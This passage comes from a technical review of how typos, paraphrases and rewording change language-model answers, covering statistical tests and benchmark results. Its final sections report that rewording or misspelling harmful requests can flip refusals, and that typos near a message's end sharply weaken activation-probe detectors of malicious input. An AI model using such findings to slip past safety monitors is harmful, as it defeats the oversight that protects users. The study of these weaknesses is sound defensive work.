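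A typo replaces whole token vectors, a change far larger than 10⁻¹⁰, so it probably falls in the third regime, though the study didn't test edits to text. Rounding error can still decide near-ties later in the answer, so a single perturbed answer can reflect both the typo and rounding. Averaging helps separate the two effects. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 slightly varied runs, their estimate of D in one direction fell from above 900 to about 600, close to the theoretical value of 615.

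### Measuring and testing the excess

The tester needs several answers to each prompt:

1. Collect k answers to the clean prompt and k to the perturbed prompt with the same settings. Alternate between the prompts so that changes in server load affect both.
2. Compute W, the mean distance over all pairs of clean answers, and A, the mean distance over all pairs of one clean and one perturbed answer.
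3. Subtract to get the excess, A − W.
4. Pool the 2k answers, label k of them "clean" at random and the rest "perturbed", and recompute the excess. Repeat this B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + n)/(1 + B), where n is the number of shuffles with an excess at least as large as the real one.

If the corruption has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and the real excess should be similar to those computed from shuffled labels. In the example, W = 0.42 and A = 0.47, so the excess is A − W = 0.05. If 300 of 10,000 shuffles give an excess at least that large, p = 301/10,001 ≈ 0.03, so the corruption probably changed the answers, though the effect is only 0.05.

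The excess can miss some changes. Suppose a model answers "yes" half of the time to the clean prompt and always to the perturbed one, and the distance is 0 for equal answers and 1 for different ones. Then W and A are both 0.5, and the excess is 0. The energy distance also uses V, the mean distance between perturbed answers:

E = 2A − W − V

Here V = 0, so E = 0.5. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) includes code for a label-shuffling test that uses energy distance.

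Fixing the order of addition and setting the temperature to 0 makes W 0, so any difference must come from the edit. But even a harmless extra space can reverse a near-tie between tokens and change the rest of a long answer. A tester who wants to know whether typos do more than harmless edits therefore still has to measure the effect of harmless edits.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the apparent effect of an edit can depend on the baseline it is compared with. The team made four kinds of edit to 100 medical cases, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding "maybe", and asked two Llama 3.1 models three yes-or-no questions about each case. To test for ordinary sampling variation, they drew ten answers per prompt and shuffled the labels within each case 10,000 times. The effect exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.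 In 12 of those 14, it was not distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

Their results also show why raw divergence can't be used to compare models. On one question, swapping the patient's gender produced almost the same divergence in both models, about 0.02. Only the larger model's result was significant, because shuffling its answers produced less than half as much divergence as shuffling the smaller model's.

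### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Comparing mean distances can miss differences in their spread. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare all the distances using a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. They use an embedding model to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which gives one set of similarities between clean answers and another between clean and perturbed answers. The effect size, ω, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, and shuffling the labels gives its p-value.

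The shuffling has to apply to the answers, not to the similarities between them. Ten clean and ten perturbed answers give 45 pairs within the clean group and 100 across the groups, but one unusual clean answer affects 19 of these 145 similarities. An earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled the similarities as if they were independent.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding a role such as "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. The table gives the number of significant results:

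| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

They conclude that smaller models are less robust. But the smaller models may seem not to react to the other roles only because their answers vary too much for the test to detect a change. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, also showed the expected pattern, since none of the medical roles had a significant effect and three of the other roles did.

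ω is hard to interpret by itself. For GPT-4, the medical roles had values between 0.20 and 0.25 that were not significant, so a value of 0.2 can mean no detectable effect. The result also depends heavily on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the test with three other embedding models, all eight roles became significant, including the doctor.

In another test, described in their poster, Rauba and colleagues changed some patient details that should affect medical advice and some that shouldn't. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the irrelevant changes, the method detected between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, depending on the model. Either most of the relevant changes had little effect on the models' output or the test was too weak to detect the effect. The researchers didn't test character or bit noise, though the method would work the same way.

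### How many answers, prompts and seeds?

The number of answers limits how small a p-value can be. Three clean and three perturbed answers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so p can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05. Five of each give 252 ways and a minimum of 0.004. If a tester checks 100 prompts separately at the 5% level, about five will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction requires p < 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for each prompt, which takes at least seven answers of each kind. The tester can instead run one test on the average excess over all prompts, shuffling the clean and perturbed labels only within each prompt, as Yang and colleagues did.

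More answers to the same prompt can't replace more prompts. A thousand answers to one question show precisely how a typo affects that question, but they show little about others. If the true excess varies between prompts with standard deviation σₚ, and each measurement adds random error with standard deviation σₐ, the standard error of the average over P prompts with k measurements each is

SE = √( σₚ²/P + σₐ²/(Pk) )

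If σₚ = 0.10 and σₐ = 0.20, the standard error is 0.023 for 1,000 measurements spread over 20 prompts and 0.009 for the same number spread over 200 prompts. Treating the 1,000 measurements as independent would give 0.007 in both cases, which is less than a third of the correct value for 20 prompts.

To calculate a confidence interval, the tester should resample whole prompts, each with all of its clean and perturbed answers, rather than individual answers. *Brittlebench* makes a related distinction between the effect of prompt changes and differences in question difficulty.

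A perturbation test uses a sampling seed, which controls which tokens the software draws, and a corruption seed, which controls where the errors fall. Varying only the sampling seed measures the effect of one particular typo. To estimate the effect of typos in general, the tester needs several corrupted versions of each prompt and should average the results for each prompt before comparing prompts.

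Reports of seed variation often cover only the randomness in sampling a model's outputs. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points over three sampling seeds on 83 maths problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems. These figures don't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which could be as much as 9 points for a score near 45% on 30 problems.

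Comparisons with baseline variation also have to use the same unit for both measurements. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling software functions. At temperature 0, only one to four tasks per model switched between right and wrong over ten runs. They also made harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces, and report that these caused 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning the same prompt.

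However, their figure for reruns is the spread of a model's average score over 150 tasks, while their figure for prompt changes is the spread of results on single tasks, which is naturally much larger. Their published correlations and standard deviations allow a rough comparison in the same unit, the share of single-task results that changed:

| Model | Between two reruns | Between two versions of the prompt |
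|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the prompt had about as much effect as running the same prompt again.

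## Do corruption tests and paraphrase tests agree?

Corruption tests and paraphrase tests often give different estimates of how fragile a model is. In *Brittlebench*, typos lowered every model's accuracy by several points, while paraphrases had little effect on most models. In other experiments, rewording did more harm than typos.

Both kinds of test score the perturbed prompt with the clean prompt's answer key, so both depend on the meaning surviving. After random corruption, the intended meaning survives only while a reader can recover it from the remaining text. After a paraphrase, it survives only if the rewriter didn't add, drop or change a fact. The tests also differ in practical ways:

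| | Corruption test | Paraphrase test |
|---|---|---|
| Control of strength | The tester sets a perturbation rate | The rewriter decides how much to change |
| Cost | Almost nothing, since a short program makes the edits | A person or a model has to write each version, and someone has to check it |
| Reproducibility | The same code and seed give the same text | Others need the saved paraphrases, since a new rewriter produces different ones |
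| Realism | Good if the program imitates real typing or scanning errors | Good if the rewriter writes the way users do |
| Failures it can reveal | Misread words, and damage copied into the answer | Dependence on particular wording, and misread relations between facts |

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured drop in accuracy can depend on which model rewrites the questions. Two small language models tidied up the same spoken-style questions, and their rewrites were identical only 4.5% of the time. On school maths problems, the two sets of rewrites lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 6.6 and 6.4 points. On programming tasks, one set lowered it by 6.3 points and the other by 11.0.

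### Typos against machine paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The perturbations fall into four main groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted small words such as "of", extra spaces, merged words and split words.
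- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona or an emotional phrase.
- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o changed the vocabulary, changed the sentence structure or reworded the question freely.

The table gives the average number of points each model lost when the prompt contained no worked examples. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
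|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

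Every model scored higher on paraphrased inputs than on inputs with word-level changes, and four scored higher on the paraphrases than on the original inputs. Five of the six open models scored lowest on inputs with meaningless padding.

The word-level averages understate the effect of typos because they also include nearly harmless edits, such as spaces around punctuation. Typos alone lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The detailed results for the open models use a different scoring method, in which the models apparently wrote out their answers instead of being scored on the probability of each option. With this method, typos lowered their scores by 7.1 to 9.3 points. The average effect of the three paraphrases ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6.

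However, the typo program's default settings gave each word a 50% chance of being selected and each character in a selected word a 50% chance of an error. If the program applied both settings as described, it altered about a quarter of all characters. The experiment therefore compared heavy corruption with paraphrases that human raters considered good, and a lower typo rate might have reversed the result.

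*Brittlebench* gives another reason for caution. A language model that paraphrases a question may make it easier by replacing unusual phrasing with standard language. Models may also do better on text that a model wrote. An average loss near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

GPT-5 was the only model that lost much accuracy to paraphrases, but it lost at least 3.5 points under every perturbation except padding, even one as harmless as adding spaces around punctuation. Part of that loss may be variation between runs, since the researchers ran each version of a prompt only once. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the scores don't show how well it does with more.

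### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

*Brittlebench* also calculates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from changes to the prompt and how much from differences in difficulty between questions. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let qᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. Then

Var(Y) = Var(qᵢ) + mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

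The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten versions and another in only five. The first term is 0.0625 and the second is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or 67%.

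The score was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. It combines all the perturbations, so it doesn't separate typos from paraphrases. It is also an upper limit on the effect of the prompt, because each version was run only once and ordinary variation between runs therefore counts as brittleness.

A high brittleness score doesn't always mean that many answers change. If a model gets every question right in nine versions out of ten, no question is harder than any other, so its score is 100%. A second model might get 50% of the questions right in every version, 14% wrong in every version, and the other 36% right in half of the versions. Its score is only 41%, although its results are just as likely as the first model's to differ between two versions, so the score is best read together with accuracy.

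On MMLU and GPQA, changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variation. *Brittlebench* suggests that many models now have similar knowledge of these subjects and differ in robustness instead. Guessing could also explain the GPQA result, because the questions are very hard and a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option each time the prompt changes.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Without worked examples, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.82 for typos, between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, and only 0.63 for added line breaks. Typos and paraphrases changed the ranking about equally, but typos lowered the scores much more.

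Those correlations don't show whether the two tests identify the same models as fragile. To check this, all eight models can be ranked by their average loss from word-level changes and by their loss from paraphrases. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.63 using the scores in the table, but 0.02 using the alternative scores for the open models. Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results give little reason to use one test as a substitute for the other.

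### When does rewording do more harm?

An older experiment found the opposite of *Brittlebench*. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. One program added typos by swapping two neighbouring letters in about 10% of words. Another replaced each noun and verb with a synonym with 20% probability, a rate chosen so that both programs would change a similar number of words. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, depending on prompt style, and typos lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4.

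The result is now mainly of historical interest. So are the results of PromptRobust, a benchmark from the same year that combined several kinds of edit and searched for harmful ones. The models are obsolete, and crude synonym replacement is hardly paraphrase. The program took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, without considering the rest of the sentence, so it produced phrases such as "three repasts per day".

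Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the question. In one example, Elsa has 5 cars, Anna has 2 more "vehicles" than Elsa, and the problem asks how many "automobiles" they have together. Some of Anna's vehicles might be motorcycles, so the problem no longer has a definite answer.

#### Typing and speaking

Hu and colleagues compared the effects of typing errors and rewording on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used a language model to rephrase written questions as a person might say them, either casually or in a prepared talk. They also had it condense the casual version, as some dictation software does. Because these transcripts are simulated, they don't contain speech recognition errors.

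The table gives the average number of points lost on GSM8K, the programming benchmark HumanEval and two multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Perturbation | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaced | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Two letters swapped | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Prepared speech | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
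| Casual speech | 5.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Compressed speech | 26.3 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Differences of a point or two may be noise. When the researchers scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

On average, spoken versions lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did when the model had to work out an answer or write a program. The multiple-choice benchmarks showed no clear difference. This may explain part of the conflict with the main results of *Brittlebench*, which come only from multiple-choice questions. Answer options can help a model understand a badly worded question.

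Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason rewording hurts performance. When Hu and colleagues used GSM1k, a newly written set of problems in the style of GSM8K, spoken versions still lowered performance about 79% as much as they did on GSM8K.

#### Second-language English

The typo study by Liu and colleagues also tested a form of rewording. They used a tool called Trans-EnV to rewrite prompts in the English of beginners with eight different native languages. The table shows the points lost on MMLU, averaged over the eight languages, with typos at the highest of the three rates:

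| Model | Beginner's English | Typos | Both together | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 19.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 |

Rewriting the questions in beginner's English lowered every model's score more than typos did, even though the questions were multiple choice. The task format therefore can't fully explain why paraphrases did so little harm in *Brittlebench*, and the kind of rewriting also matters.

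For three of the models, the two losses nearly add up. LLaMA-3-8B lost much less to the combination than the sum, probably because many of the questions it got wrong after one change were the same ones it got wrong after the other. (The paper reports a gap of about 11 points between the sum and the combined loss for GPT-5.2 as well, but its accuracy scores give a gap of less than 1 point at every typo rate.)

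On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, the order reversed. Typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 25.5 points, and beginner's English lowered it by 14.1. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the drops were 19.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. A program checks the answers against fixed rules, so a typo in the word that states a requirement can make the model fail. Which test looks harsher can therefore depend on the benchmark, even for the same model and the same edits.

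### Did the edits keep the meaning?

If rewording a question changes its correct answer, a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. Part of the drop in scores attributed to rewording may therefore come from faulty rewrites.

Hu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each rewrite still asked the same question. They then recalculated the losses using only the questions that passed. The losses below are relative to the clean score and averaged over six benchmarks:

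| Rewrite | Passed | Loss on all questions | Loss on questions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech | 94% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Casual speech | 89% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Casual speech, tidied | 83% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Casual speech, compressed | 73% | 24.1% | 14.9% |

Removing the questions that failed the check cut the loss from compression by more than a third but hardly affected the loss from casual speech. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model that wrote most of the rewrites, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The researchers read 20 maths problems that had passed the check but that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly only in the clean version, and found that three had changed meaning.

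Liu and colleagues treat the beginner's versions as equivalent to the originals. But simplifying vocabulary can remove a technical term that an exam question depends on. Some of the 15 points that GPT-5.2 lost on MMLU may therefore be due to missing information.

The paraphrases in *Brittlebench* were probably better. Three AI experts rated them on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A highly rated paraphrase can still change the correct answer. For example, changing "at least five" to "more than five" could pass as a good paraphrase, but it excludes the number 5.

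The researchers checked whether questions still had the same answer after typos and the three other word-level changes most likely to alter meaning. Human experts reviewed a sample, and GPT-5 compared 2,400 pairs of clean and perturbed questions and found only five in which the perturbation had removed or changed essential information. One kind of failure was damage to phrases such as "greater than".

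This check probably overestimates how readable the typos were. The human reviewers and GPT-5 saw the clean question next to the damaged one, which makes misspelled words much easier to recognize. A stricter check would ask people to answer the damaged question without seeing the clean one.

### What different failures do the tests find?

Typos mainly make it harder to recognize words, while rewording can make it harder to see how the facts in a question fit together. In the 20 maths problems that Hu and colleagues read, Llama 3.1 8B made no arithmetic mistakes. It misunderstood or lost one of the facts in 11 of them and answered the wrong final question in five.

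In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. One DVD has been played 356 times and another 135 times, so the plays left are (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. The casual version stated the limit in a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both DVDs together, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509. A typo test is unlikely to find this mistake, because typos leave the sentence structure intact.

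Adding filler words such as "um" to clean questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing them from the casual versions didn't recover any of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to run-on sentences and other changes in structure.

Corruption tests can find a different problem, where models copy damage from the prompt into their answers. When *Brittlebench* applied word-level changes to HumanEval, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often reproduced split words in their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs couldn't run even when their logic was right.

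In Hu and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, typing errors lowered scores by at most 2.5 points on average. They used different models and milder errors, and they changed only the task description, leaving the names in the code intact. Comparing the two studies' results therefore requires knowing which part of the prompt was damaged in each.

Reasoning can also help with one kind of perturbation and not the other. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with its thinking mode off and on. The table shows the points lost in each mode:

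| Perturbation | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter replaced | 7.3 | about 0 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

With thinking on, the model recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost to typing errors but almost none of what it had lost to rewording. A misspelled word usually keeps enough letters to be identified, while compression may remove a fact that reasoning cannot restore. With 164 problems, a difference of 1.8 points is three answers, so the exact values are uncertain.

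Reasoning helped less in *Brittlebench*. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, deleted small words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The results don't directly conflict, because the typos in *Brittlebench* were more severe and the other two edits aren't spelling errors.

Zheng and Saparov found a similarly uneven effect in 2023 when they added solved problems with the same kind of perturbation to the prompt. Accuracy generally improved on problems with synonyms but not on problems with typos. They suggest that the models had already seen many typos in training.

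### Why can prompts with the same meaning give different answers?

Two prompts with the same meaning reach the model as different vectors. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) analyse how much this difference can affect the next token. They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point with a straight line.

Let x and x′ be the vectors for two prompts, and let p(y|x) be the probability of token y after the first. If g is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of the steepest increase in ln p(y|x), then

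ln p(y|x′) − ln p(y|x) ≈ g · (x′ − x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most ‖g‖ ‖x′ − x‖. The log probability can therefore change a lot only if the model is very sensitive at that point or the two vectors are far apart. For example, if the gradient has length 2 and the vectors are 0.5 apart, the bound is 1, so the probability can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

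Liu and Chu report that large language models spread out prompts with the same meaning, whereas smaller neural networks place similar inputs close together. The limit therefore stays high even for prompts that a person would consider equivalent. It also correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which suggests that it reflects real differences in behaviour.

The answer may stay the same even when the limit is high. If x′ − x is at right angles to the gradient, the approximate change is 0, however far apart x and x′ are. The approximation is also most accurate for small steps, and a full paraphrase may be a large step.

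Liu and Chu also found that the template, the fixed text around a question, usually affects the model's token scores more than the question does. This fits the large losses from padding in *Brittlebench*. A tester who rewords only the question may therefore miss an important source of variation.

### Is there a common unit of strength?

To determine whether models handle typos or paraphrases better, a tester would need to make both perturbations equally strong. Edit distance is the simplest measure of strength, but it exaggerates how much rewording changes a prompt, just as it does with answers. Changing "cars" to "automobiles" takes ten single-character edits, while changing it to "cras" takes two, although the synonym is easier to read.

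Edit distance doesn't work even for comparing different kinds of typos. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or repeating letters lowered them by only 2.4.

Hu and colleagues measured how many of the clean question's tokens remained after each of 18 perturbations. Models lost less accuracy when more of these tokens remained, with a correlation of 0.79. The number of new tokens was a much weaker predictor of accuracy loss.

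However, perturbations with similar token survival can do very different amounts of harm. Adding filler words left 94.7% of the original tokens intact and lowered scores by 2.6 points, while deleting some articles and prepositions left 94.2% intact and lowered them by about 0.2. Token survival also doesn't measure whether a missing token mattered. Replacing "car" with "automobile" changes the token but keeps the meaning, while deleting "not" removes one token and reverses the meaning of a sentence. Tao and colleagues found that word edits and character edits that change the same number of tokens can have very different effects on sentence embeddings.

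Human readability is in principle the best unit, because both tests assume that a person would still give the same answer. A tester could give one group of people the typos and another the paraphrases, without showing either group the original questions. The tester could then adjust the typo rate until both groups answered equally accurately and quickly. This would cost far more than running a corruption program, and the results would depend on the readers. Second-language speakers, for example, might find typos harder and simple wording easier than native speakers do.

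None of the studies compared here matched the two kinds of perturbation in this way, so their results can't show that models are generally more sensitive to one than the other. Changing the typo rate alone can reverse which kind lowers accuracy more. In Hu and colleagues' tests, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. When every word contained one, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30 to 40 points, more than it did with any of the rewrites.

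Comparisons that use the same perturbed prompts don't need a common unit. For instance, testing Qwen3-8B with and without thinking on the same typos and rewrites showed that thinking helped with only one of the two. A tester can also compare several models on one fixed set of paraphrases if someone has checked that the paraphrases keep the same correct answers.

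## Does small corruption change safety-relevant behaviour?

Typos can make a model answer a harmful request it would have refused, or refuse one it would have answered, so the overall refusal rate may hardly change. The best-measured damage is to detectors that classify messages using the model's internal activations. In one test, such a detector missed more than five times as many malicious messages when there were about three typing errors per message.

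Misspelling a request can change whether a model answers it, even if the model still interprets the request correctly. Good scores on misspelled exam questions therefore don't show that safety-relevant behaviour is unchanged.

### Do typos change refusals?

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) made realistic changes to harmful queries, such as typos and paraphrases, and checked whether the safety of the answers changed. They tested several open models with safety training. Some safe answers became unsafe, while some unsafe answers became refusals. They conclude that safety training is fragile and depends on context.

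A change in a model's response after a typo is evidence that the typo had an effect only if responses change less often when the prompt stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts five times each, without changing them, on four small models at temperature 0. For 5% to 12% of the prompts, the responses were classified differently across runs as refusals, partial answers or full answers, partly because the judge model was inconsistent.

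In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested how typos affect Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each model 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts in three versions, one clean, one with a few ordinary typing errors and one with much heavier damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the answers. In 27 of 294 comparisons on harmful prompts, the model switched between refusing and complying, 12 times towards refusal and 15 times towards compliance. The refusal rate therefore fell by only 1 percentage point, although 9% of the decisions changed.

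Ordinary typing errors probably caused few of these flips. The paper reports flip rates of 20%, 16% and 8% for the three models under heavy damage, or about 22 flips in total. It describes these as flips towards compliance, but there were only 15 of those, so the rates must cover both directions. The remaining flips, about five in 147 comparisons, came from ordinary errors and could be normal variation.

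People can also exploit small edits deliberately, which tests of accidental errors don't measure.

#### Rewording with a proper control

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied rewording instead of typos, but they also measured how much answers varied between repeated runs. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms, including the standard English wording, a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, and sent them to five models at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. When they repeated the standard wording five times on two of the models, no safe answer became unsafe.

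The title says that a single wording underestimates the risk. This is true of the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one form, which was 27.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 14.9% in the standard wording. But that share can only rise as testers add more forms. The average over the five forms, calculated here from the published rates, is lower than the standard score for three of the five models:

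| Model | Unsafe answers, standard wording | Average of all five forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% |

Testing a model only on the standard wording of each request can overstate how often it answers unsafely on average and still miss many requests that it sometimes answers unsafely.

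Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 safe prompts that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones. For 6% to 18% of them, the model answered the standard wording but refused another form. The harmless and harmful prompts covered different subjects, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes decisions less stable in general, not only less safe. All five models are now out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

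### Honesty, persuasion and flattery

In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested whether small changes to a prompt affect three safety-relevant behaviours other than refusal: honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used two existing evaluations, MASK for honesty and APE for persuasion, and wrote their own for sycophancy.

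GPT-4o mini produced 26 variations of each base prompt, from formatting changes and typos to changes in tone and framing. The researchers ran the unchanged prompt 20 times and each variation four times on each of 14 models of widely differing capability. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more stable.

Effects varied across models and evaluations, with no clear order from typos to framing and no clear link to capability, so the results supported neither expectation. In the sycophancy test, however, nearly all the models changed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt. This pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. Presenting the situation as hypothetical had the most consistent effect. It raised sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a few old Llama models account for much of that trend.

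The project took five days and used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so its results may not hold for other prompts. Four repeats are too few to detect moderate effects. If a model behaves dishonestly half of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is 25 percentage points over four runs and 11 over 20. The judges scored honesty and persuasion as yes or no but sycophancy on a continuous scale, which may be why the effect was easiest to see in sycophancy. Many scores were close to the minimum or maximum, which left little room to measure a change in that direction.

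*SyPS* (2026) reports that several models became more or less sycophantic depending on social cues in the prompt, such as a request for validation. These cues contain information about what the user wants, so they differ in kind from typos. The evidence that typos alone affect honesty or sycophancy is very weak.

### What is an activation probe?

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of a message, such as whether it is malicious, from a model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for every token. A probe takes much less compute than having a second language model check the message, and it can flag the message before the first model answers.

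The simplest kind is a linear probe. If x is the activation vector at one token, the probe computes

s = w · x + b

where w and b are values learned from labelled examples. The operator sets a threshold, and any message with a higher score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malicious messages but also flags more harmless ones. Operators therefore often fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that trigger an alarm, and measure the true-positive rate, the share of malicious messages that do.

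### How do typos affect a probe?

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. It used the activations at the last token of the user's message. They then made up to five small edits to each test message, averaging 3.3 characters:

- a neighbouring-key typo in the last word
- another neighbouring-key typo earlier in the message
- a misplaced capital letter
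- a full stop in place of a question mark
- an added or missing final full stop

With typos in the messages, the probe's true-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 malicious messages, it would miss 146 instead of 26. The 85.4% rate already assumes that the operator resets the threshold for messages with typos, so adjusting the threshold can't recover the loss.

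The AUC, where 1 is perfect separation, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993 because most scores barely changed. The median malicious message kept nearly the same score, but one in 20 fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an evaluation that reported only AUC would hide most of this damage.

#### Why position matters

A typo changes the activations most at the token where it occurs. In all three models, a single wrong letter rotated the activation vector at that token by 43° to 56° on average, without much change in its length. About ten tokens later, the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size.

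For a vector of length R, a rotation by angle θ moves it a distance of about 2R sin(θ/2), so the probe's score can change by at most

|s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

A rotation of 50° moves the vector by 0.85R. A typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final vector by 4.7°, which moved it by 0.08R, so the largest possible change in the score is about a tenth as large as for the 50° rotation.

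Most of the test's edits fall near the end of the message, where they harm this probe most. David and colleagues don't claim that their mixture matches real typing, and the same number of errors spread over a long message would probably do less harm.

They also tested probes that combine activations from several tokens. The table shows the loss in true-positive rate, in percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

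| Tokens used by the probe | Few errors, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of all tokens, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
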